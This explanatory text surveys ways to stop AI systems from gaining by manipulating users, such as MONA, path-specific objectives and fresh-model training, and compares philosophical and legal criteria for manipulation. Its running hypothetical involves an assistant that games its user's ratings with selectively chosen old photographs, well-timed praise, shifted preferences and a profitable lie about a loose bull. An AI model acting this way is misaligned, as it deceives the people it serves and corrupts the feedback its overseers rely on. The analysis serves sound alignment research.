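In *direct learning*, the AI tries to maximise the person's true reward function. It does not know this function, so it treats what the person says and does as evidence about it. The assistance games that Emmons and colleagues studied work this way. The AI's score depends on the true state of the pond and on Mara's true preferences, so her answers can affect the score only by changing what the AI does next. When a variable can affect the score only through the AI's own later actions, the AI's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. On the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to her as soon as it can. Mara's AI would have a reason to ask her what she wants.

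An incentive to gather information can itself be a problem. Everitt and colleagues mention an AI that forcefully interrogates its user. Direct learning also depends on an assumption about how people's words and actions reflect what they want. Developers have to supply this assumption because the AI never observes the true reward function. If it is wrong, the AI may dismiss a real correction as uninformative. The usual assumption, that people choose roughly rationally, doesn't account for evidence that the AI itself has distorted.

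Direct learning also assumes that what the person wants is fixed. If the AI can change Mara's preferences, and its target is whatever she prefers at the time, it can affect its score by changing them. It would then score 8.2 for the dead pond once she had come to like it.

The diagrams can be extended to people who change by letting the AI's actions alter the intended reward function. Treating this as a change in the person's beliefs blurs the distinction between beliefs and preferences, and makes direct learning appear to reward an AI for tampering with beliefs. An AI that is aiming at living fish, and knows that the fish are probably dead, gains only if Mara stops caring whether they are alive, not if it convinces her that they are. Direct learning therefore removes the incentive to corrupt her belief about the fish but leaves the incentive to shift her preferences. Applying a frozen reward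 function to her beliefs removes the incentive to shift her preferences but leaves the incentive to corrupt her beliefs.

A related proposal uses the reward function that the AI would have learned if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Nothing the AI actually does to Mara can change that function. But developers would need a good model of how her wishes would have developed, and the AI may ignore corrections that she would not have made under the harmless policy. Suppose the AI tells her that the fish are invasive and she cancels the order. If she would never have learned this under the harmless policy, the AI keeps stocking the pond, because she would still have wanted the fish.

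### Training a fresh model

Developers can also separate the AI that influences a person from the AI that benefits. They use people's ratings of one model's output to train a new model from scratch, and don't update the old one. The old model then gains nothing from what its users come to believe or want in the next round. Anthropic has trained assistants this way, although it did so to get better data, not to protect people from influence.

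This works only between rounds, because within a round the evaluator reads a model's answer and her rating counts for that same model. In the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues described earlier, evaluators approved wrong answers within minutes of reading them, and training a new model afterwards would not have prevented this. The remedy therefore works best against slow changes, such as a gradual shift in taste. It also rules out methods in which the person corrects the AI in the middle of a task. The new model also learns from people the old one has already changed. If Mara now likes dead ponds, her ratings will teach the new model to leave ponds dead, even though neither model gained by changing her.

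*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies a similar idea to each step of a task. At each step the AI receives an immediate reward and an overseer's approval of its action. The overseer can consider long-term consequences, but later rewards don't count towards the AI's present choice. The paper proves that the AI has a control incentive over the immediate reward, the approval and the state its action leads to, but none over later states and rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive over all of them.

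An AI trained like this gains nothing by sending the first of many pictures of a dark pool unless the overseer likes that picture. It can still gain by sending old photographs, because they take effect in a single step. If Mara is the overseer, the AI can also gain by influencing her beliefs and preferences at the moment she gives approval.

### Path-specific objectives

Because developers often can't say which preferences an AI should encourage, Farquhar and colleagues would rather give the AI no reason to influence preferences than reward it for producing the right ones. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. Someone's political views are an example, because people may disagree about how to rank them, or think it wrong for a company to enforce a ranking. A market price can also be delicate, because deliberately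 influencing it may be illegal.

A *path-specific objective* credits an action only with the effects that do not pass through the delicate part. The developers choose a default action. For each action the AI might take, they calculate the score that would follow if the delicate variable had the value it would have had under the default:

score of action *a* = U(effects of *a*, with Z as it would have been under the default action)

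Here Z is the delicate variable. Changing Z gains nothing, because the calculation replaces the changed value with the default one.

In one example, an AI wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific objective calculates every score as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the AI takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the AI takes the short way, because it still responds to where the person actually is. It also has no reason to help the person out of the river, since the objective excludes any benefit that comes from moving them.

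The default can come from simulating a policy that the developers trust, from a rule about how the variable usually changes, or from leaving the variable as it is now. The default must not depend on the AI's action, or the incentive returns. The score is difficult to calculate because it combines the effects of one action with the effects another action would have had. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments cannot in general measure such effects beyond a single step, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions.

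They tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender system, with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the service, because they thought it fair to earn loyalty with good recommendations. When choosing which recommenders to copy, the path-specific version compared them as if users' interests had followed the default. With all three kinds of default, interests drifted less, accuracy hardly changed, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which moves the recommenders between groups of users, slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end.

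The path-specific objective slowed the drift but did not stop it. In this simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests, and accurate ones changed them faster. The method makes an AI safe only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that the AI is unlikely to do harm if it influences the variable without an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which is easy to open if you know where to press but hard to open by fumbling.

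Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and hear from many sides. That is plausible for someone who reads several newspapers, but less so for someone who spends hours a day with a single assistant. They also give an example where the method would fail. If the content that most interests a user also happens to radicalise them, a system will radicalise them even if it has no incentive to. One example is enough to prove a variable unstable, but they know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable.

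### What happens when beliefs are the delicate part

A path-specific objective works better for preferences than for beliefs. Suppose the default is honest work on the pond, after which Mara's belief that there are living fish averages 0.6. The table gives the AI's scores for honest work and for the two tricks described earlier, in which the AI skips most of the work.

| What the score uses | Honest work | Selected photographs | Changed values |
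|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's actual beliefs and preferences | 6 | 9 | 8.2 |
| Her actual beliefs and default preferences | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Her default beliefs and actual preferences | 6 | 6 | 9.2 |
| Her default beliefs and default preferences | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Holding Mara's preferences at the default means the AI no longer gains by changing her values, as intended. Holding her beliefs at the default removes the gain from the photographs, but the AI then gets 6 whether or not it restores the pond. The pond affects Mara's rating only through her belief, so an objective that leaves out her belief also leaves out the fish. Holding both at the default leaves the AI with no reason to do anything.

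A path-specific objective for beliefs therefore needs another way to measure the outcome, such as a later inspection with a net. With that measurement, developers could score the pond directly, and Mara's belief about it would no longer affect the score. Her beliefs would still matter when she acts on them.

### Why a ban on belief change forbids informing

The constrained real-time reward objective comes close to banning the AI from changing beliefs at all, because it keeps a person's cognitive state on its natural course, and that state can include beliefs.

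A message informs someone only if it changes the probability they give to something. If Mara gives a flood a probability of 0.1 both before and after a message, and her other beliefs haven't changed either, she has learned nothing. A rule that her beliefs must develop as they would without the AI therefore forbids the AI to tell her anything she would not have learned at the same time anyway. It couldn't warn her that a medicine is dangerous, or tell her that her sums are wrong or that a fish species is invasive. It also couldn't correct a false belief that another AI had given her, because she would have kept that belief without the correction.

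The rule is also too weak, because the test for influence that Carroll and colleagues use compares the probabilities of beliefs and ignores whether the beliefs are true. Suppose Mara relies on an accurate sign that warns her of floods, which happen one day in ten. An AI could hide the sign on the day of the flood and put it out on a dry day instead. The probability of each belief could stay the same, but Mara would be wrong on both days.

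A milder rule would forbid the AI to change her beliefs on average. This would allow accurate news if her expectations were already right on average. If the road floods one day in ten and she always hears the truth, her belief in a flood will be 1 on that day and 0 on the other nine, which averages to the 0.1 she started with. But if she thought the road flooded one day in twenty, accurate reports would raise her average belief from 0.05 to 0.1, so the rule would forbid them, even though people with mistaken expectations are the ones who most need accurate reports.

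Developers could also ban influence over just a few sensitive subjects. This may work for a narrow product such as a navigation app, which has little need to change anyone's politics. It is harder for a general assistant because beliefs are connected. If the assistant tells Mara that the road has flooded, she might conclude that the council neglects its drains and vote differently.

### The flooded road

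If a ban goes too far, one could instead remove only the incentive, so that the AI may change beliefs but gains nothing by doing so. This also has a drawback.

Suppose Mara is about to drive into town and thinks the road has a 0.1 probability of being flooded. Taking the road is worth 10 to her if it is dry and −20 if it is flooded, while a detour is worth 4 either way. Given her beliefs, the expected value of taking the road is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so she plans to take it. The AI can see that the road is flooded.

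If the AI says nothing, she drives into the flood and the result is −20. If it warns her and she believes it, she takes the detour and the result is 4, a gain of 24. An ordinary objective based on how the journey turns out for her therefore gives the AI a strong incentive to warn her, and the warning improves the result by changing what she believes.

Suppose the developers use a path-specific objective that treats her beliefs as delicate, with saying nothing as the default. The score is then calculated as if she believed the chance of a flood was 0.1, whatever the AI says. With that belief she takes the road, so the score is −20 with or without a warning. If interrupting her counts as even a small nuisance, the AI scores higher by staying silent.

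Making an honest warning the default does not help. The calculation then assumes that she knows about the flood and takes the detour, whatever the AI does. The AI scores 4 whether it warns her or says nothing, so it still has no incentive to warn her. It might do so anyway, out of a habit learned elsewhere in training, but training on this objective wouldn't correct it if it stopped.

### Scoring by the facts

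Developers could instead let the AI influence Mara's beliefs, but score it on what actually happens to her, judged by the preferences she had at the start. This combines a frozen set of preferences with Carroll and colleagues' suggestion to score outcomes as the person would if their beliefs were correct.

The combination handles the earlier cases well, provided that developers can find out the facts and Mara's original preferences. The AI earns 6 for honest work, 1 if it sends the selected photographs and 1 if it teaches her to like dead ponds. It earns the full 24 for the flood warning. The objective rewards the AI for informing Mara whenever the information leads her to a better choice.

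But the objective would also reward a lie that led her to the same choice. The AI could tell her that a bull is loose on the road. If she believed it, she would take the detour and the score would be 4, the same as after a true warning, so the AI would have no reason to prefer the truth.

It can even give the lie a higher score than the truth. Mara will take the detour only if her probability of a flood rises above 0.2, because the road is then worth less than 4. Suppose flood warnings have often been wrong, so she thinks a warning is only twice as likely when the road is flooded as when it is dry. A true warning then raises her probability from 0.1 to 2/11, or about 0.18. The road still seems worth about 4.5, so she drives into the flood. If she would believe the story about the bull, the AI scores 24 points more for telling it than for telling the truth.

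If the AI is certainly right about the flood, there is a case for telling this lie, since it leaves her better off by her own standards. But the AI may be wrong, and if the road is dry, the detour leaves her 6 worse off. An honest warning gives her something to check, for example by ringing a neighbour who lives by the river. If she believes the story about the bull, she won't think to ask about the water, so the AI's mistake is more likely to go unnoticed.

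Planning further ahead gives the AI some reason to be honest, because Mara may ignore its next warning if she discovers the lie. This reason is weaker when she is less likely to find out, so it is weakest for an AI that lies well.

Developers could also count deception as a loss in itself. If Mara would give up 5 points to avoid being lied to, the lie still gains the AI 19 points. A penalty above 24 would prevent this lie, but not one told to save her from something worse. A rule against false statements would remove the need to choose a penalty. But it would not cover the photographs of the pond, since the fish in them were real and the AI need not have said when it took them.

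## Criteria for telling information from manipulation

A rule that lets Mara's AI warn her about a flood but stops it sending her old photographs needs a criterion for telling the two apart. An influence might count as manipulation because it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, harms the person or gets around their reasoning, because the person can't see it, or because the AI intends it or gains by it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al.) treats incentive, intent, covertness and harm as four axes on which definitions differ, and doesn't settle on a definition of its own.

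### Four hard cases

Less obvious cases are more useful for choosing between criteria than a lie told for profit, which counts as manipulation under almost any of them.

A stop-smoking assistant shows a smoker a real photograph of a diseased lung. She already knows the risks, and the assistant has told her that its purpose is to help her quit. Its developers reward it for every user who quits. The photograph frightens her, and she quits.

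Mara's AI tells her that she chose the right plants for her pond, just before it asks her to rate its work. She did choose well, but the praise puts her in a good mood, and she gives a 7 instead of a 6. The AI has learned that praise at this moment raises ratings, and it plans its messages accordingly.

The AI's underwater sensor fails, and the AI reports that the fish are alive when they are dead. It would have reported that they were dead if the sensor had shown that. Mara believes the report and rates the work 9.

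The last case, truthful but selective evidence, comes from economics. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to question and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report everything he finds.

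Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets the most convictions with a test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the judge then convicts 60, of whom 30 are innocent.

| | Test points to guilt | Test points to innocence |
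|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the test points to guilt, the judge's belief rises from 0.3 to 30 / 60 = 0.5, and she convicts. When it points to innocence, she knows that the defendant is innocent. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

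The prosecutor can't win convictions in more than 60% of cases. A rational judge's belief in guilt after seeing the evidence must average out to her belief before it, which here means 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If she convicts only when her belief is at least 0.5, it can reach that level in at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of cases. The test helps the prosecutor because it loses him no convictions. When it makes the judge certain that a defendant is innocent, she acquits, but she would have acquitted without the test.

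The prosecutor's test does not make the judge more accurate. With no evidence, she acquits everyone and is right 70 times in 100. With the test, she is again right 70 times, about the 30 guilty defendants she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits. A complete investigation would have made her right every time. The prosecutor has not lied or hidden a result, and the judge's beliefs are all correct given the evidence, but he chose that evidence to suit himself.

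This case involves no preference shift. Kamenica (2019) lists three ways to influence what someone does: changing their incentives, making an action easier, and giving them information. Bayesian persuasion is the third, and in the 2011 model the prosecutor can't affect what the judge gains from a verdict.

### Accuracy

Under the simplest criterion, an influence informs a person if it brings their beliefs closer to the truth than they would otherwise have been, and manipulates them if it moves their beliefs further away. This criterion is useful because people can apply it wherever the facts are available, without knowing how the AI works.

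The accuracy criterion needs two refinements. It has to compare average accuracy over many cases, because honest evidence sometimes misleads, as when Mara saw clear water over dead fish. It also has to measure the accuracy of the beliefs that matter to the decision. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a traveller who hears about recent plane crashes ends up better informed about crashes but worse informed about the risk of flying.

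Under these refined criteria, the prosecutor counts as informing the judge. One common measure of error is the squared gap between a belief and the truth, where guilt counts as 1 and innocence as 0. Before the test, the judge's average error is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. After it, her error is 0.25 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.15. But the test also moved her belief about 30 innocent people from 0.3 to 0.5, and all 30 went to prison.

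The accuracy criterion also wrongly counts the honest mistake as manipulation, because the mistake made Mara's belief about the fish much less accurate. Few people would say that an AI with a broken sensor had manipulated her. A defender can reply that the criterion still identifies what needs fixing, and that blame is a separate matter. This is a fair reply from a developer, who has to repair the sensor either way, but it gives up the claim that accuracy defines manipulation.

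The more serious counterexamples involve people whose beliefs are accurate. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026) retells a story by the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer takes him to the hospital and asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules require her to admit him, so the man has manipulated her without giving her any false beliefs.

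Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure also work on people who understand the facts. An accuracy test can reasonably be limited to influence on beliefs, but an AI that stopped lying to a user and started nagging them for a better rating would then pass it.

### Incentive

Some definitions of manipulation require that the manipulator benefit from the target's response. For an AI, this means having an incentive to influence the person. The criterion is useful because developers can apply it before release, and because removing the incentive prevents the system from learning the behaviour. Carroll and colleagues expect incentives to explain a large share of the manipulation that AI systems learn.

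Counting every AI system rewarded for changing people's beliefs as manipulative is too broad. For example, a system might choose the order of maths exercises to help students learn. Its developers reward it for changing what students believe about maths, and it would be useless if it didn't. Some researchers have nonetheless proposed treating all deliberate influence as manipulation, arguing that nobody can agree which influence is harmful. Under that rule, the maths tutor manipulates its students, and an assistant manipulates Mara if it warns her about a flood because her safe arrival raises its score.

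The criterion also misses some cases. A language model can pick up manipulative phrases from novels and internet arguments and use them where they do not help it meet its objective. One reply is to consider the whole training process, including the data, not only the objective. That would help explain where the phrases came from, but it would not show that the model had an incentive to use them.

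All four hard cases involve an incentive to influence someone. The developers reward the assistant when smokers quit, praise raises Mara's rating, the false report raises it further, and the prosecutor gains from each conviction. Such an incentive is therefore a good reason to inspect an AI, but weak evidence that it has done anything wrong.

### Intent

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They use intent to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. An AI trying out random behaviour may do something covert and harmful once, and it seems wrong to call that manipulation, even if the AI's objective rewards it.

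The researcher Hal Ashton defines intent more exactly. A system intends a result if it had other actions available, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. To check the last two conditions, developers need to know what the AI expects to happen and what it is aiming at. In a language model, that information is hard to find among billions of numbers. Developers can instead test behaviour by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the AI adapts. If a user stops responding to praise and the AI then tries gratitude, and after that guilt, it seems to have been planning to influence the user all along.

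The main advantage of an intent criterion is that it doesn't count honest mistakes as manipulation. But intent to influence is not enough for manipulation, because teachers and doctors have it too, as do the stop-smoking assistant and the prosecutor. A stricter criterion could require intent to mislead the person, but it would not count the prosecutor as manipulative, since he doesn't care whether the judge is right.

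The philosopher Kate Manne offers a well-known counterexample to that stricter version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who, she thinks, neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty and seem designed to, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Marcia Baron, another philosopher, proposes a middle position, in which a manipulator must aim to get the other person to do something and be reckless about how. Someone who insists on conscious intent can deny that Joan is manipulative, but would then have to say the same of young children, whose schemes are often obvious to others but not to the children themselves.

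The dispute over intent matters more for software. The encyclopedia considers a program that tests many versions of a website and keeps whichever sells most. The program may settle on a design that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. Some philosophers say that such a program manipulates in a looser sense, and others prefer to call its behavior "manipulation-like". Another option is to hold its designers responsible if they didn't take enough care to prevent this. The label makes no difference to the person looking at the website, so intent is more useful for assigning blame than for deciding what to prevent.

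### Covertness

Several philosophers define manipulation as influence that the target doesn't notice. The encyclopedia calls the version by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum especially influential. They define manipulation as "hidden influence", which the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of the ways an AI is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because people can't consent to influence they don't know about and may fail to resist it.

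The prosecutor's case shows how much it can protect a person to know how evidence was produced. He can get at most 60% of defendants convicted because the judge knows how the test works. If he used a test that pointed to guilt for everybody, she would ignore it and acquit. Suppose instead that he could hide the design, and she wrongly thought the test pointed to guilt for only one innocent person in ten. A result pointing to guilt would then raise her belief that the defendant was guilty to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07), or about 0.81. He could use the test that points to guilt for everybody, and she would convict all 100 defendants. Mara was in a similar position when she received the photographs, because she didn't know how the AI had chosen them.

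The usual counterexamples to covertness as a criterion for manipulation are guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which are hard not to notice. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warn that relying on it can backfire in such cases. Defenders of the criterion have replied that the influence may be obvious while the intention behind it is hidden. This is true of Iago, who wants Othello to take him for a friend, but not of a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the parent knows what the nagging is for.

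Carroll and colleagues instead call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, coercion if the person knows about it and doesn't agree, and manipulation if it is hidden. But they also say that coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option. A parent who gives in to a child's nagging knows about it and hasn't agreed to it, but could have said no. The nagging therefore fits none of the three categories.

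It is also unclear how much a person has to know about an influence for it not to be covert. Hardly anyone understands how a recommender system chooses videos or why a chatbot phrases things as it does. If people have to understand this, nearly everything these systems do is covert, but if they only have to know that they are interacting with an AI, almost nothing is. Asking people doesn't settle this, because they may misunderstand the system, and asking whether an AI changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes.

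Covertness still separates the hard cases better than incentive or intent does. The smoker knows what the photograph is for, the judge knows how the test works, and nobody is hiding anything when the sensor fails. Mara hears the praise but probably doesn't know why it came when it did, and if she does know, she can discount it.

### Harm

People care about manipulation largely because it can hurt someone. Carroll and colleagues consider a definition by Jonathan Richens and his co-authors, under which an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off without it. The definition needs a baseline. Using the person's starting point would count a news service as harmful for keeping people informed. Using what they would have become without the AI again requires defining inaction, which is difficult, and means accepting that outcome as the standard even if people would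 have become more polarised on their own.

Harm to the person's interests is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) gives the example of someone who hears good arguments for feeding a child a nutritious meal and doesn't know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The arguments led to harm, but nobody manipulated anyone. Manipulation can also leave a person better off. The encyclopedia gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision, which benefits her, though it would have been better still to help her by other means.

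El-Sayed and colleagues reply by distinguishing two kinds of harm. *Outcome harm* comes from what the person ends up believing or doing. *Process harm* comes from how they were influenced, because manipulation damages a person's autonomy even when it does them good. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm and rational persuasion never does. This explains what is troubling about Tonya's friend, but process harm can't be the test for manipulation, because we have to identify the manipulation before we can find the harm.

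*Evaluating Manipulation (2025)* gives a reason to distrust manipulation even if only outcomes matter. Manipulation replaces a person's choice about their own life with the choice of an outsider, who probably knows less about that life. Tonya's friend may have been right, but a general practice of steering people for their own good would often go wrong. This argument applies more strongly to an AI that knows a user from a few messages than to one that has years of her diaries.

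The encyclopedia also separates what manipulation is from when it is wrong. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's feelings to find a hidden bomb is manipulating him, and is probably right to do so. If the definition of manipulation included harm, we would have to deny that the interrogator is manipulating the terrorist in order to say that he is probably right.

A criterion based on harm sorts the hard cases differently. The smoker is frightened but gains years of life. The false report harms Mara if it leads her to pay for a dead pond, and the praise harms her only if something important depends on one extra point. The prosecutor's test leaves the judge no worse off, but it sends 30 innocent people to prison. Without it, 30 guilty people would have gone free. The test doesn't change the number of wrong verdicts, but it changes who is harmed by them, and a criterion that counts only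 harm to the person influenced would ignore that.

### Getting around a person's reasoning

Under the last criterion, an influence is manipulative if it works by bypassing the person's reasoning. This criterion explains the sense that manipulation treats people as devices to operate. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers".

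Taken literally, the criterion covers very little. The encyclopedia lists ten manipulative tactics, including flattery, exaggeration, guilt, nagging and making someone doubt their own judgment. None of them completely bypasses the target's reasoning, as hypnosis or subliminal advertising would if they worked as claimed. Some manipulation even depends on good reasoning. Suppose a candidate with no religious beliefs fills his speeches with biblical phrases. Religious voters reasonably infer from them that he shares their values, and vote for him because of it.

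A looser version counts any influence that isn't rational as manipulation. This includes Irving's tactics, but also the photograph of the lung, a parent asking a child how she would feel if somebody did that to her, and dressing up for a job interview. One could count fair emotional appeals as rational, since emotions are often part of good reasoning, but then one has to decide which appeals are fair, which is close to the question the criterion was supposed to answer.

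Noggle's (2025) *Mistake Account*, set out in *Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake can be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or too much attention to something that hardly matters. Fear of lung cancer fits the facts of smoking, so the photograph doesn't cause a mistake. Praise for Mara's choice of plants is true, but letting it raise her rating of someone else's work is a mistake, so the well-timed compliment counts as manipulation. For nagging and emotional blackmail, Noggle says the mistake is *akrasia*, or acting against one's own better judgment, as when the parent buys the phone despite knowing it would be better to refuse.

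Noggle's account covers more cases than any rival, but it has trouble with cases of pressure. Someone who gives in to emotional blackmail may have correctly judged that keeping the friendship is worth more than getting their way, in which case they aren't acting against their own judgment (akrasia). Noggle could say that giving in is a reasonable response to a threat, so the blackmail isn't manipulation, but most people would still call the blackmailer manipulative. People also disagree about whose standards decide what counts as a mistake. If the influencer's own standards do, a sincere believer in a quack remedy can't manipulate anyone into buying it. If the standards are objective, the honest mistake about the fish counts as manipulation unless the account also requires an intention.

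El-Sayed and colleagues adapt the criterion so that developers can apply it to text. A manipulative output is likely to change a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. A rationally persuasive output is likely to change them by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They add that arguments in language the listener can't follow do not count as rational persuasion.

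Akbulut and colleagues, whose experiments with Gemini build on this work, give a practical reason for judging the process. Before release, developers can observe what a model writes much more reliably than how its words will affect millions of people. But the number of manipulative tactics they counted was a poor guide to how many people changed their minds. Akbulut and colleagues also require the influence to be deliberate, which El-Sayed and colleagues' definition does not. The praise before the rating would count under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition even if it were only a habit left over from training, but it might not count under Akbulut and colleagues' definition.

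El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite sound evidence about exercise and shame a client about his body in the same conversation. Identifying which sentences inform and which manipulate would be more useful than judging the conversation as a whole.

### Whether the influencer cares about reasons

None of the standard criteria fully captures what is wrong with the prosecutor's choice of test. The judge reasons well, nobody hides anything from her, and her beliefs improve. One defence of the prosecutor is that he had to choose some investigation, and every investigation leaves something out. Defenders of *nudges*, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice, use the same argument. They say that since a surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, the surgeon might as well choose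 the one that leads patients to the better decision.

The encyclopedia's reply is a story about a crowded underground train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. A man on his way to a job interview recognises a rival candidate and deliberately bumps him out of the door as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what he did. Likewise, an AI has to leave most of the information it has out of any answer, but this doesn't excuse leaving out whatever would lower its rating.

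Michael Klenk's account of manipulation comes closer to identifying what the prosecutor did wrong. In his view, a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method shows them reasons to do what the manipulator wants. The prosecutor fits this description because he would have chosen a less accurate test if it had produced more convictions. So does Mara's AI, which would have praised her plants even if they had all been dying. The AI with the broken sensor does not, because it was trying to report the truth. Whether the stop-smoking assistant manipulated depends on whether it would have shown a faked lung just as readily if fakes worked better.

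Klenk's account also faces a counterexample. Suppose a salesman would say anything to sell a car, but this car is excellent, and the quickest way to sell it is to explain honestly why. He gives the buyer only good reasons, and the buyer has no complaint. An AI trained only on ratings is in the same position whenever the truth happens to earn high ratings. Klenk could accept that the salesman is manipulative and say that the buyer was lucky. A developer may find this verdict more useful, because an AI that informs people only when doing so earns high ratings will stop informing them when it doesn't.

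The table shows which cases each criterion counts as manipulation.

| Criterion | Graphic warning | Well-timed true praise | Honest mistake | Selective evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes beliefs less accurate | no | no | yes | no, on average |
| The influencer has an incentive | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The influencer intends the influence | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The influence is covert | no | yes, unless she sees its purpose | no | no |
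| The outcome is harmful | no | only if much depends on the rating | yes | not for the judge, but for innocent defendants |
| Gets around reasoning, taken literally | no | no | no | no |
| Uses any non-rational influence | yes | yes | no | no |
| Induces a mistake | no, if the fear fits the risk | yes | yes, unless it must be intended | no |
| Doesn't care about reasons | only if a fake would have served as well | yes | no | yes |

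The criteria give conflicting verdicts on every case, and no two rows match. Some philosophers conclude that no definition will ever fit. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the encyclopedia discusses, thinks that cases of manipulation resemble one another to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests that applied ethicists often don't need a definition, because they can name the feature that makes an influence look suspicious and ask whether that feature is a problem. This is sensible advice for AI developers, since secretly selecting evidence and appealing to guilt need different remedies.

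### The law in the European Union

Lawmakers have to draw a boundary because they must say what is illegal. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, combines several of the criteria. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to them or someone else.

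The ban thus requires both an effect on reasoning and harm. Intent matters less, since an effect on behaviour is enough without it and, according to a recital to the Act, a provider need not have intended the harm. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban, distinguishing it from manipulation by its openness and respect for people's autonomy.

None of the four hard cases clearly falls under the ban. The warning does the smoker good, one extra point on a rating is not significant harm, and a sensor failure is not a manipulative technique. The prosecutor's test does significant harm to other people, but it improves the judge's information. Mara's old photographs are deceptive, though a dead pond might not be significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue for testing models against a lower standard than the Act's, because researchers can't ethically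 cause significant harm in an experiment and some manipulation matters even when its harm is below that threshold. They add that small harms to many individuals can add up to a large one for society.

The Act refers to behaviour and decisions, not to what people want. Franklin and colleagues criticised this in the draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, because an AI might change someone's preferences now and their behaviour only much later, and the ban might not cover the connection. They proposed that the Act should also prohibit systems that "purposefully and materially manipulate or distort" preferences. The final text still doesn't mention preferences. Under it, the months of dark pools would matter only once Mara made a harmful decision because of them, and someone would then have to trace the decision back to the pools.

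Their proposal has problems too. They define a preference as any mental process that produces a sense of liking or disliking. That includes derived preferences, so Mara's dislike of her restoration plan after she learns that the fish are invasive would count as a change in preference. Whether the AI broke the law would then depend entirely on the words "manipulate or distort". They also define an informed decision as one made with comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and no manipulation. If the Act adopted that definition, a court would have to decide whether someone was manipulated before it could decide whether their decision was informed, but the Act uses the impaired decision to identify the manipulation.

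### The rules developers set for their models

AI companies also publish their own rules, which cover ordinary conversations as well as those that end in significant harm. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids the model from influencing people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also forbids creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. As a test for covert influence, it suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling a person how it is influencing them.

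These rules fit the hard cases better than any single criterion does. The photograph of the lung is accurate and relevant to smoking. The praise is accurate but irrelevant to the quality of the AI's work, and Mara's AI could hardly disclose why it chose that moment. The ban on false impressions rules out the old photographs but allows honest mistakes. It applies less clearly to the prosecutor, who selects evidence without creating any false impression.

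OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, covers the prosecutor more directly. Since February 2025 it has said that a model should not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and its examples of steering include concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising some viewpoints. The prosecutor conceals nothing, but choosing a test because it will produce convictions is steering in this sense.

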